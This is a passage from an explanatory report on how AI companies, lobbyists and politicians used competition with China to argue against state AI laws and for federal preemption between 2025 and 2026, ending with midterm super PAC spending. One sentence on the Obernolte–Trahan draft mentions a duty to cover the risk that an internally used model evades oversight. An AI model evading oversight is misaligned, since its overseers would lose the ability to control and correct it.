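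Licensing could still slow developers down. Google complained that negotiations with data owners are often unpredictable and lengthy, and a model trained on trillions of words draws on far more owners than any company could bargain with individually. The cost of licensing would depend on what courts demanded and on whether authors and publishers set up collective licenses. Lehane's requests were mild compared with the warning. He asked the government to follow the court cases and weigh in where it saw a threat to innovation, discourage other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American companies, and release more of its own data.

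### Google and Microsoft against the chip rule

Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, which it called a "chaotic patchwork". It was more open than OpenAI to federal regulation in their place, as long as the rules dealt with particular uses of AI and did not make developers liable for what customers did with their models. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also asked for voluntary federal testing that other countries would accept in place of their own.

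Google urged the government to oppose disclosure requirements that reveal trade secrets or give adversaries a "roadmap" for getting around a model's protections. This request bears directly on laws like SB 53, and it uses national security to argue against disclosure rules, the lightest kind of safety rule. The concern is reasonable for a detailed account of how a safeguard works, but much weaker for a description of how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Google itself recommended publishing model cards, which are short reports on what a model can do and how its developer tested it.

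Google described a "global AI competition" and warned that the American lead was "not assured", but it named China only in a passage on patents. US patents granted to Chinese holders had risen by more than 30 percent in a year, and Google feared that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to obstruct American companies.

Google then used competition to argue against strict chip controls. The company, itself a U.S. cloud provider, wrote that the Diffusion Rule might undermine the administration's economic goals by placing "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It supported the rule's security aims and asked for more resources for the agency that enforces export controls. But in the same submission, Google appealed to American competitiveness to oppose both state laws that might slow American developers and a federal rule meant to slow Chinese developers by keeping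 advanced chips from China.

Microsoft explained how the two could be consistent. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that countries in the second tier would look elsewhere if they could not count on American technology, and that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". Smith's examples included Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel, according to GeekWire. If those countries bought Chinese systems, the caps would lose American companies customers and influence and bring money to their Chinese rivals. But Chinese companies could supply those countries only if they could make enough good chips.

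Smith wanted to keep part of the rule. Meyer reports that Microsoft asked for more money to enforce a section requiring the most advanced exported chips to go to data centers that the US government certifies as secure. The company said this was needed because small operators in Asia and the Middle East were renting out computing power without asking who was using it. Enforcement would make it harder for Chinese developers to rent banned chips. It would also burden small competitors of Microsoft, which planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year.

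The disagreement over chips is partly about what it means to be ahead. The lead can mean the number of months between the best American and Chinese models, which keeping chips out of China protects, or the share of the world that runs on American technology, which caps on sales to friendly countries may reduce. Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing worldwide, stressed global share when they criticized the chip rule. Industry complaints about state safety laws usually depend on the gap between models.

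Microsoft's formal submission was more cautious than Smith's post. It asked for energy, training and access to data, and for continued support for NIST, the federal standards agency, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Axios did not list preemption among the requests. Where Microsoft named China, it did so alongside Iran, North Korea and Russia as a source of "emerging threats", in a passage urging American defense and intelligence agencies to adopt domestic AI models. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the responses, also quotes Microsoft's argument that people must trust AI before they will adopt it widely, which implies that some safeguards speed up adoption.

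### Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

Meta spent most of its submission defending open-weight models. It worried that the government might restrict their export, and called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer. Meta argued that if American open models were off the market, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies would set the standard on which the rest of the world builds, and authoritarian values would spread with it.

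A restriction on releasing model weights might well have this effect. But any model that Meta releases to the world is also available to Chinese developers. Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Whether open release helps the United States on balance depends on how much the country gains from other countries' use of American models and how much Chinese developers learn from them. The passages that Platformer and the Harvard study quote address only the gain to the United States.

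Meta also warned that differing state laws would create an "unworkable regulatory environment" and asked for preemption. It went further than OpenAI on copyright, urging Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Such an order could guide federal agencies but not bind the courts that decide copyright cases.

Andreessen Horowitz emphasized China much more than it had in its 2024 letter to Wiener. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), a public summary of the firm's comments, warned that without rules that let startups compete, the United States risked "surrendering" its leadership, above all to China. It argued that the federal government should regulate AI model development because the market for models is national, while states should police harmful conduct within their borders.

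They mainly recommended regulating harms rather than model development. They wrote that the law forbids using a computer to hurt someone but doesn't dictate how to build one. Existing laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights would apply to AI in the same way. Like the firm's argument against SB 1047, this one doesn't address preventing harm, though governments inspect some products, such as medicines and aircraft, before anyone may sell them.

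Ramaswamy and colleagues supported the recommendation by citing the difficulties of startups, some of which have no lawyer on staff. But the size thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53 largely exempted such companies. The complaint applies better to broader state laws, such as Colorado's law on discrimination by high-risk AI systems.

The firm was as emphatic as OpenAI about copyright. It told the White House that "access to training data is now the most important factor" in global AI leadership, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations*. Google had called energy the core constraint on infrastructure, and Meta had centered its case on open models. Each company's view of what would decide the race with China closely matched its own business needs. A company knows its own bottlenecks best, so any one of them could be right, but they cannot all be right about which factor matters most.

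| Company | Preemption of state laws | Copyright | Export controls | How China comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for companies that join voluntary federal testing | Preserve fair use | Keep three tiers, add countries to the top one, tighten controls on China | A rival set on leading by 2030, which gains from American state laws |
| Google | Yes, for frontier models, with a national framework | Preserve fair use and exceptions for data mining | Loosen the Diffusion Rule, improve enforcement | By name only on patents; otherwise "global AI competition" |
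| Meta | Yes | Declare training fair use by executive order | None on open models | DeepSeek will set the world's standard if American open models disappear |
| Microsoft | Not among its main requests | Access to data | Fewer countries under caps, stricter checks on data centers | A security threat, and the winner if the Diffusion Rule stays |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, for model development | Clarify that the law protects training | Absent from its public summary | An adversary that may build the technologies of the future |

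Preemption had wide support beyond these companies. Axios reported that IBM asked for it and that the trade group TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards were in place. Within months, Congress was debating a broader moratorium.

### How a Harvard study sorted the responses

The Harvard study is the most systematic account of the responses. Carvão and colleagues read 45 of them closely, including those of 16 large technology companies and four venture capital groups. They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort the full set by type of organization and by worldview. The model could choose from six worldviews and gave most comments a primary and a secondary one:

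- accelerationists, who want speed and few rules;
- responsible AI advocates, who stress fairness and accountability;
- open AI innovators, who favor open models and shared data;
- safety advocates, who worry about catastrophic risks;
- supporters of public interest AI, who stress rights and welfare;
- national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset.

After 485 comments were discarded as unserious, off-topic or too vague, 16 remained from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and 9,318 from everyone else.

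In their close reading, Carvão and colleagues placed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the accelerationists. They classified Microsoft, IBM and Intel mainly as responsible AI advocates, though these companies also preferred voluntary standards to binding rules. Venture capital firms were the most opposed to regulation. Companies generally showed little interest in safety, with Anthropic the notable exception. Nearly all the companies wanted the United States to lead in AI, but they disagreed about how much regulation was compatible with that.

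The machine-made labels need more caution, especially for large companies. Sixteen firms with two labels each make only 32 labels, so each label accounts for about 3 percent of the total. If the model misread two or three submissions, the group's shares would shift noticeably. Before choosing Gemini, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on worldview about 85 percent of the time, but their agreement does not show that either was right. The researchers corrected a few errors by hand but did not report how often the labels matched those of human readers.

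The model's labels cannot serve as evidence that companies linked competition with China to deregulation, because the prompt builds that link into its categories. It lists "compete with China" among the phrases typical of accelerationists, a group it defines partly by a dislike of regulation. But a company that wanted to compete with China through tight chip controls and mandatory testing, as Anthropic did, could also use that phrase. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on key phrases alone. Another instruction was to label comments about American leadership in a global race as those of national security hawks, so the same sentence could count toward either worldview.

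The grouping of commenters also makes the measured gap between industry and civil society harder to interpret. Trade associations count as civil society in the full data set, so TechNet's call for a moratorium falls in the same category as comments from civil rights groups, while Andreessen Horowitz counts as a small technology company.

The public comments had a different emphasis from the companies'. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom were concerned about copyright, according to IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. Only a small minority of the responses therefore shared the companies' view of fair use. This does not measure public opinion, because people who answer a government request are not a random sample of Americans.

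### What the Action Plan adopted

The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Its first sentence places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). The plan has no legal force, but on the same day Trump signed three executive orders that bind federal agencies.

IAPP compared the plan with 755 comments from companies, nonprofits and other organizations. The two matched most closely on infrastructure. Many commenters had asked for more energy and data centers, and the administration went beyond their suggestions by promising faster permits, partly through weaker environmental rules. The plan also backed worker training and cooperation between government and industry. Meta got support for open-source AI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists that support among the plan's provisions, along with model evaluations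 and national security assessments.

One of the three executive orders promoted exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning packages that combine different layers of AI technology (International Trade Administration, 2025). This resembles Lehane's wish for other countries to build on American AI. The government had already announced in May that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and stop enforcing it in the meantime (Winston & Strawn, 2025). That suited Google, which disliked the rule, better than OpenAI, which had wanted to keep the rule's three tiers and revise them.

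The companies did not get preemption of state AI laws. The president could not grant it alone, and Congress had just declined to pass a moratorium on those laws. The administration did about as much as it could without Congress. It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding, and to limit that funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. Neither OpenAI nor Google had proposed these measures in March.

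The plan did not mention copyright, although the companies had warned that it could decide the race. Trump took their side in the speech launching the plan, saying that copyright enforcement should not go so far as to inhibit innovation. Before the speech, the Association of American Publishers had reacted positively to parts of the plan, Publishers Weekly (2025) reported. The plan also omitted federal privacy legislation, which Google had requested, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. IAPP found that many organizations had wanted such guardrails, including some that otherwise shared the administration's enthusiasm for fast development.

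The administration had announced its goals before it asked for comments, and the companies shaped their requests to fit. Lehane opened with a quotation from Trump's January order, and Google quoted Vance on its first page. Because the administration had asked how to achieve dominance with fewer burdens and then published a plan for doing so, the comments may have changed very little. The overlap between the requests and the plan therefore does not prove that the companies wrote the policy. Much of what the plan adopted, such as faster building of data centers, also had so many supporters that no single company can claim credit for it. Some of the administration's priorities came from elsewhere. Few organizations had asked for action against "woke AI", which became the subject of an executive order, and the plan was tougher on export controls than most commenters had suggested.

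The gaps also don't prove that the companies lacked influence, because public comments are only one way to reach the White House. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that by early 2026, top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly called Andreessen Horowitz before any other outsider when they considered moves affecting AI companies. They called the firm's chief lobbyist, Collin McCune, one of the three people who signed its public recommendations in March 2025.

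## How was it used in the campaign to override state laws?

China came up at nearly every stage of the campaign to override state AI laws, though politicians and trade groups raised it more often than company executives did. The campaign reached Congress in May 2025, while the White House was still writing its Action Plan. Supporters tried a budget bill, then a defense bill, then an executive order. In 2026, some of them began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state ones.

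### The Senate hearing of May 2025

On May 8, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" (Lima-Strong, 2025). Cruz wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the early internet, and cited a 1998 law as a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. The law originally lasted three years, and it stopped states from imposing certain taxes, a much narrower limit than stopping them from regulating an industry.

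Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, raised the connection between state laws and the American lead in AI. She said the lead had shrunk to about six months and asked Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. Altman said it would be "quite bad", because he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules, and asked for one "light touch" federal framework. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), he said that American-led AI had to prevail over "an authoritarian one", but he did not mention China or state laws.

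Nobody at the hearing estimated how long state AI laws would delay a model. The longest regulatory delay that any witness gave a figure for was the wait for a federal wetlands permit, which has nothing to do with AI safety. Smith said that permit takes 18 to 24 months for a data center, while Microsoft usually gets its state and local permits in six to nine months.

Altman offered Europe as a warning, saying that OpenAI releases some products there months late because of a long approval process. Such delays hurt European customers, but they affect when people can use a finished model and don't show that European law slowed OpenAI's research. Altman also called DeepSeek "not a huge deal", though he still thought the American lead was small. Two months earlier, Lehane had used DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that the lead was narrowing.

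Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval before release. Altman called the idea "disastrous", and the other three broadly agreed. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then pointed out that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and Altman told him that self-regulation was not enough. In an interview afterwards, Cruz described his question more broadly, saying he had asked about heavy-handed European-style regulation at any level, including a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. But we can infer little about a disclosure law like SB 53 from the witnesses' alarm about approval requirements.

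In his last question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states or some other form of preemption. None of the four mentioned China in reply. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single federal approach sounded good. Smith said it would let the federal government lead on product safety and pre-release reviews, which implies that Washington would have some rules of its own.

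### The moratorium in the House

The moratorium that House Republicans proposed days later included no such rules. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, added it to President Trump's budget bill. The committee approved the bill 30 to 24 on May 14, along party lines. Legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025).

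Guthrie chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans had 53. However, the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out of budget bills any provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. Republicans therefore linked the moratorium to $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with AI, as Inside Global Tech explained. Guthrie said the moratorium would protect this project from state laws that "can jeopardize our technological leadership", according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee*.

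Other House Republicans gave different reasons for overriding state laws. Gus Bilirakis of Florida said that heavy-handed regulation would hand AI leadership to China, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Jay Obernolte of California cited Congress's power over interstate commerce and the difficulty of navigating 50 sets of laws. He hoped the moratorium would not have to last the full ten years, according to DLA Piper.

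The House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22. By then the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, with an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The China argument could not justify a moratorium that broad. Most state AI laws cover subjects such as sexual deepfakes and political advertising. Enforcing them does not delay the training of frontier models, so suspending them would not help the United States stay ahead of China. A moratorium limited to rules on frontier development would have fitted the argument much better, and would have affected only a handful of laws and bills.

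### Who lobbied for it

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* noted that this was a change for Microsoft, which had not mentioned preemption in its March submission to the White House.

The companies mostly let trade associations speak for them. Chip Pickering, a former congressman who heads INCOMPAS, lobbied on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* quotes him calling the moratorium good for American leadership and "equally important in the race against China". None of those four companies would comment on the lobbying, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states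 regulating AI*. But a Microsoft executive, Fred Humphries, defended the idea in public, warning of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise complained of "confusing" state rules in Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Some people in the industry, however, thought the ban would favor the largest companies and shield developers from responsibility for foreseeable harm, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Push to Block State Rules*.

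OpenAI reported spending about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported spending about $24 million in 2024. Each quarterly report gives one total and lists the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but doesn't divide the total among them. Nobody can tell from these reports how much Meta spent on the moratorium rather than on other subjects, such as children's privacy. Lobbyists don't have to record their arguments either, so the reports don't show how often they brought up China.

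Much of the spending is also missing from the federal reports. Trade associations file under their own names, and states have separate disclosure rules. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills such as the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Advertising aimed at the public can also go undisclosed. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, announced a seven-figure advertising campaign for the moratorium. Obsolete found that the group's recent ads featured American manufacturers, one of whom said, "we can't let China get the upper hand".

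### The opponents' case

In the Senate, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a "temporary pause" that states would have to comply with to get a share of additional broadband funding. The Senate parliamentarian accepted that this satisfied the Byrd Rule, but 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the proposal, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Anthropic also opposed it.

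The attorneys general had a direct stake because they enforce the state laws. In a joint letter that May, they argued that the moratorium would end reasonable state efforts against known harms before Congress had written any protections of its own. This is the opponents' most persuasive point. When Congress has overridden state rules, it has usually replaced them with federal ones. The moratorium would have removed the states' rules for up to ten years with no replacement, on the expectation that a later Congress would act. The companies would also have had less reason to accept a federal law, because they would already have had what they wanted from one.

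Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended the right of states to legislate. Sanders had been Trump's press secretary and supported the rest of the budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, argued that states had passed laws on online privacy and deepfakes while Congress had failed to do so. She wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to imitate a musician's voice without consent.

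A state's success in protecting singers doesn't show that it can judge the risk of a biological weapon, and a governor has little reason to consider the burden a state law places on people elsewhere. But the moratorium's supporters had not separated laws that protect groups like singers from laws on risks like biological weapons, so every popular state protection became a reason to vote against the moratorium.

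Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, attacked the China argument. In an op-ed published after Congress had come close to passing the moratorium, he called the idea that regulation would lose the race a "fraud" by companies that wanted to make a profit, Axios reported. Murphy had met AI companies and investors in Silicon Valley in March 2025, and an aide said their message was that everything is worth it to win against China. Murphy thought the companies were really racing one another to market. He also recalled that Altman and others had embraced regulation in his office before Trump returned to power and backed away from it afterwards.

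This evidence does not prove the accusation of fraud. A company can want profits and still be right that a rule would help China, and Altman told the Senate that he had grown more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more. Murphy's observation about competition between American companies is more useful. If OpenAI hurries a release to get ahead of Google, a rule that binds both could relieve that pressure without changing which of them is ahead. Whether the rule would also reduce the American lead over China depends on how long it delays releases, and "everything is worth it" does not address that question. Murphy wanted American companies and standards to prevail in the rivalry with China, and argued that this required regulation.

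### The 99–1 vote

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That condition could have greatly weakened the exemption, because companies could have used it to challenge almost any costly rule. On Monday night, Blackburn withdrew her support. She said that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025).

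Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in moving to strike the whole provision. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that Cruz voted to strike it, and that the one senator who did not, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the whole budget bill. The margin therefore exaggerates the opposition to the provision. Many Republicans would probably have accepted the compromise, and they abandoned it only once it was certain to fail.

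Cruz blamed opponents who "hated the moratorium", including China, Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader. He left out the Republican governors and attorneys general who also opposed it. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also invoked China, telling StateScoop that America could not win a global race if it shackled its companies with conflicting state rules. Neither man answered the objection that had defeated the moratorium, that people would lose protections and get nothing in return.

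### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters soon tried again. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to block state laws, after five states had passed significant ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In September, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. In an op-ed reproduced in his *ICYMI*, he presented the bill as a step toward winning the race with China. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft embraced his light-touch approach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025).

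In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump urged them on in a social media post on November 18, calling for one federal standard and warning that China would otherwise catch up easily. The national security argument suited a defense bill, but the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and some Republicans again objected to preemption. Congressional leaders left it out of the final text in early December.

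On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It describes a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and says that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. The order also makes complaints that have little to do with a foreign rival. Differing state laws are hard on startups, it argues, and some of them push developers to build ideological bias into their models. Its main instructions were these:

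- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that, in the government's view, interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal law.
- The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and make states that have them ineligible for part of their federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to look for ways in which federal standards might override state ones.
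- Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, were to draft a preemption law for Congress.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. State laws stay in force unless Congress, a court or an agency with the necessary authority overrides them. The commerce argument is also hard to win in court. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The broadband condition is easier to defend in court only if Congress gave the Commerce Department enough discretion when it created the program.

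The order could still discourage legislators, especially in poorer states that need the federal money or cannot easily pay for a long lawsuit. Two of the largest states went ahead anyway. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their power to protect children, and could still decide where data centers go. The White House opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI. The proposal was more careful than the moratorium, but it too would have removed state rules on frontier safety without replacing them with binding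 federal ones.

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more balanced trade. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, had four other sponsors, two from each party. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave in place laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A document from Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data. It also said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards.

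In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have to cover the danger that a model used inside the company evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest developers would also face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

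| Proposal | State laws it targets | Duration | Federal safety duties in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI regulation | Ten years | None | Passed the House |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Nearly all, with exemptions for children and performers | Five years | None | Abandoned before the 99–1 vote |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers burdensome | No fixed term | None | Signed, but cannot repeal state laws |
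| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and some others | No fixed term | No new regulator | Not enacted |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on AI development | Three years | Published safety plans, audits, daily fines | Not enacted |

As written, the draft is tougher on frontier developers than SB 53, which requires no audits and sets much lower fines. Anyone who opposed SB 53 because it would slow American companies has even more reason to oppose this draft. The draft's sponsors said they wanted to keep America in the lead, but the statements they issued with it did not name China. Trahan described AI itself as a threat to national security, which makes security a reason to regulate.

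Labor unions, consumer advocates and other House Democrats still opposed the draft, Tech Times reported. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry groups opposed it too. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify preemption.

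Part of the dispute is about where development ends and use begins. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging suicide. That looks like a rule about use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue in court that the state was regulating development. Opponents therefore had some reason to worry that the draft would override more state laws than its sponsors intended.

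### From China to uniformity

By then, the leading developers had found a way to accept state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in May 2026. Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism" and said that if enough big states passed similar laws, they would "de facto create a national standard", according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. He also suggested that China might take part in a global system for governing AI.

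Nine months earlier, Lehane had complained to Newsom that Chinese companies would escape state rules. They would escape SB 315 just as easily, but the state laws had since come to resemble one another. OpenAI's support for SB 315 suggests that it cared more about consistency, and about how much each law required, than about whether Chinese developers would have to obey.

The administration and industry-funded super PACs kept using the China argument. Axios reported that AI companies still wanted a single federal standard and said that conflicting laws would hold them back. Uniformity had been the companies' more consistent demand since the 2025 hearing, and they could argue for it just as well if China had no AI industry.

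### The best case for one national standard

A frontier developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. It can't easily build a separate version for each state, so it will tend to follow the strictest state's rules across the country. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, warned in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) that California could in effect dictate AI policy for everyone else. People in the other 49 states would live under rules written by legislators they cannot vote out, whereas Congress is accountable to voters in every state.

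A national rule could also make people safer. It would cover developers in states that have no rules of their own, and one agency would receive every incident report, so it could notice when two companies had the same problem. Engineers who now prepare similar reports for several states could spend that time on testing. At the May 2025 hearing, Smith added that because Congress never passed a national privacy law, most large American companies apply practices that comply with Europe's. A country without its own standard has less say in the rules its companies follow.

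None of this shows that a federal standard must be light or that Congress must forbid states to go further. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California usually allows 15 days, but a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. Such differences cost money but don't make compliance impossible. If Congress set only a minimum, every American would get basic protection, but the strictest state would still decide what developers do. Adding a maximum would make the rules uniform, but states could not respond when a new danger appeared and Congress was slow to act. The three-year limit in the Obernolte–Trahan draft is one compromise, because states would regain their powers unless Congress renewed the law.

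### After the midterms

By September 2026, more members of Congress were willing to regulate AI development, but they had no quick way to do it, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). News From The States reported that the only AI measure likely to pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Neither the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, nor the Senate draft of September had become law by early December. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

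Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, predicts that the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, predicts that the threat of a veto will push Congress toward lighter rules. The threat also gives Democrats a reason to consider offering Trump preemption, which he has wanted since 2025, in exchange for binding safety duties.

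## Did the argument reach voters, and do they accept it?

During the 2026 midterm elections, opponents of strict AI rules had enough money to present the China argument to voters on a large scale. They made the argument when announcing their campaign and recruiting supporters, but their election advertisements often didn't mention AI at all. Polls suggest that most Americans would choose safety rules over faster AI development, though the majority shrinks when pollsters explicitly say that the United States might fall behind.

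### Two networks funded by the AI industry

Leading the Future, the larger network, launched in August 2025 with a planned $100 million. It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, reports that it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Smaller backers include the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir.

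The group passes most of its money to other super PACs. It had paid out roughly $52 million by the start of November 2026, including $20 million to Think Big, which aims its messages at Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which aims its messages at Republicans.

The founders of Leading the Future copied a strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that the method is to build a large fund, punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and reward allies in both parties. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. Such a group can influence legislators without changing any voter's mind about AI, because legislators only have to believe it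 might spend against them.

The rival network, Public First, supports AI safety rules. Its main organization, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, but Anthropic has announced gifts to it totaling $40 million. Koltai found that Public First Action had passed about $24 million to three super PACs, most of it to one that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. According to Sledge, Anthropic required that the company's own money not be spent on elections.

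Both networks therefore depend on AI companies or on people who profit from them. Public First Action says it is fighting "Big Tech", though Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* pointed out that the group's only disclosed donor was a company then worth $380 billion.

### What Leading the Future said about China

In its launch announcement, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", stifle innovation or keep people from benefiting from AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned that the wrong policies risked "ceding the future of AI" and with it American economic strength and national security, but he didn't name a law that would have this effect.

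Two months later, the group's leaders set up a nonprofit, Build American AI, to advertise on issues instead of candidates. It planned to spend at least $10 million by the spring on ads for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Like Public First Action, the nonprofit can keep its donors secret.

Build American AI recruited supporters through online advertisements that asked people to submit their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Transformer found that the advertisements had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March 2026 and had drawn 10 to 12 million views. The group had paid roughly a dollar for each of the more than 500,000 names on its list, and it then described these people as grassroots supporters.

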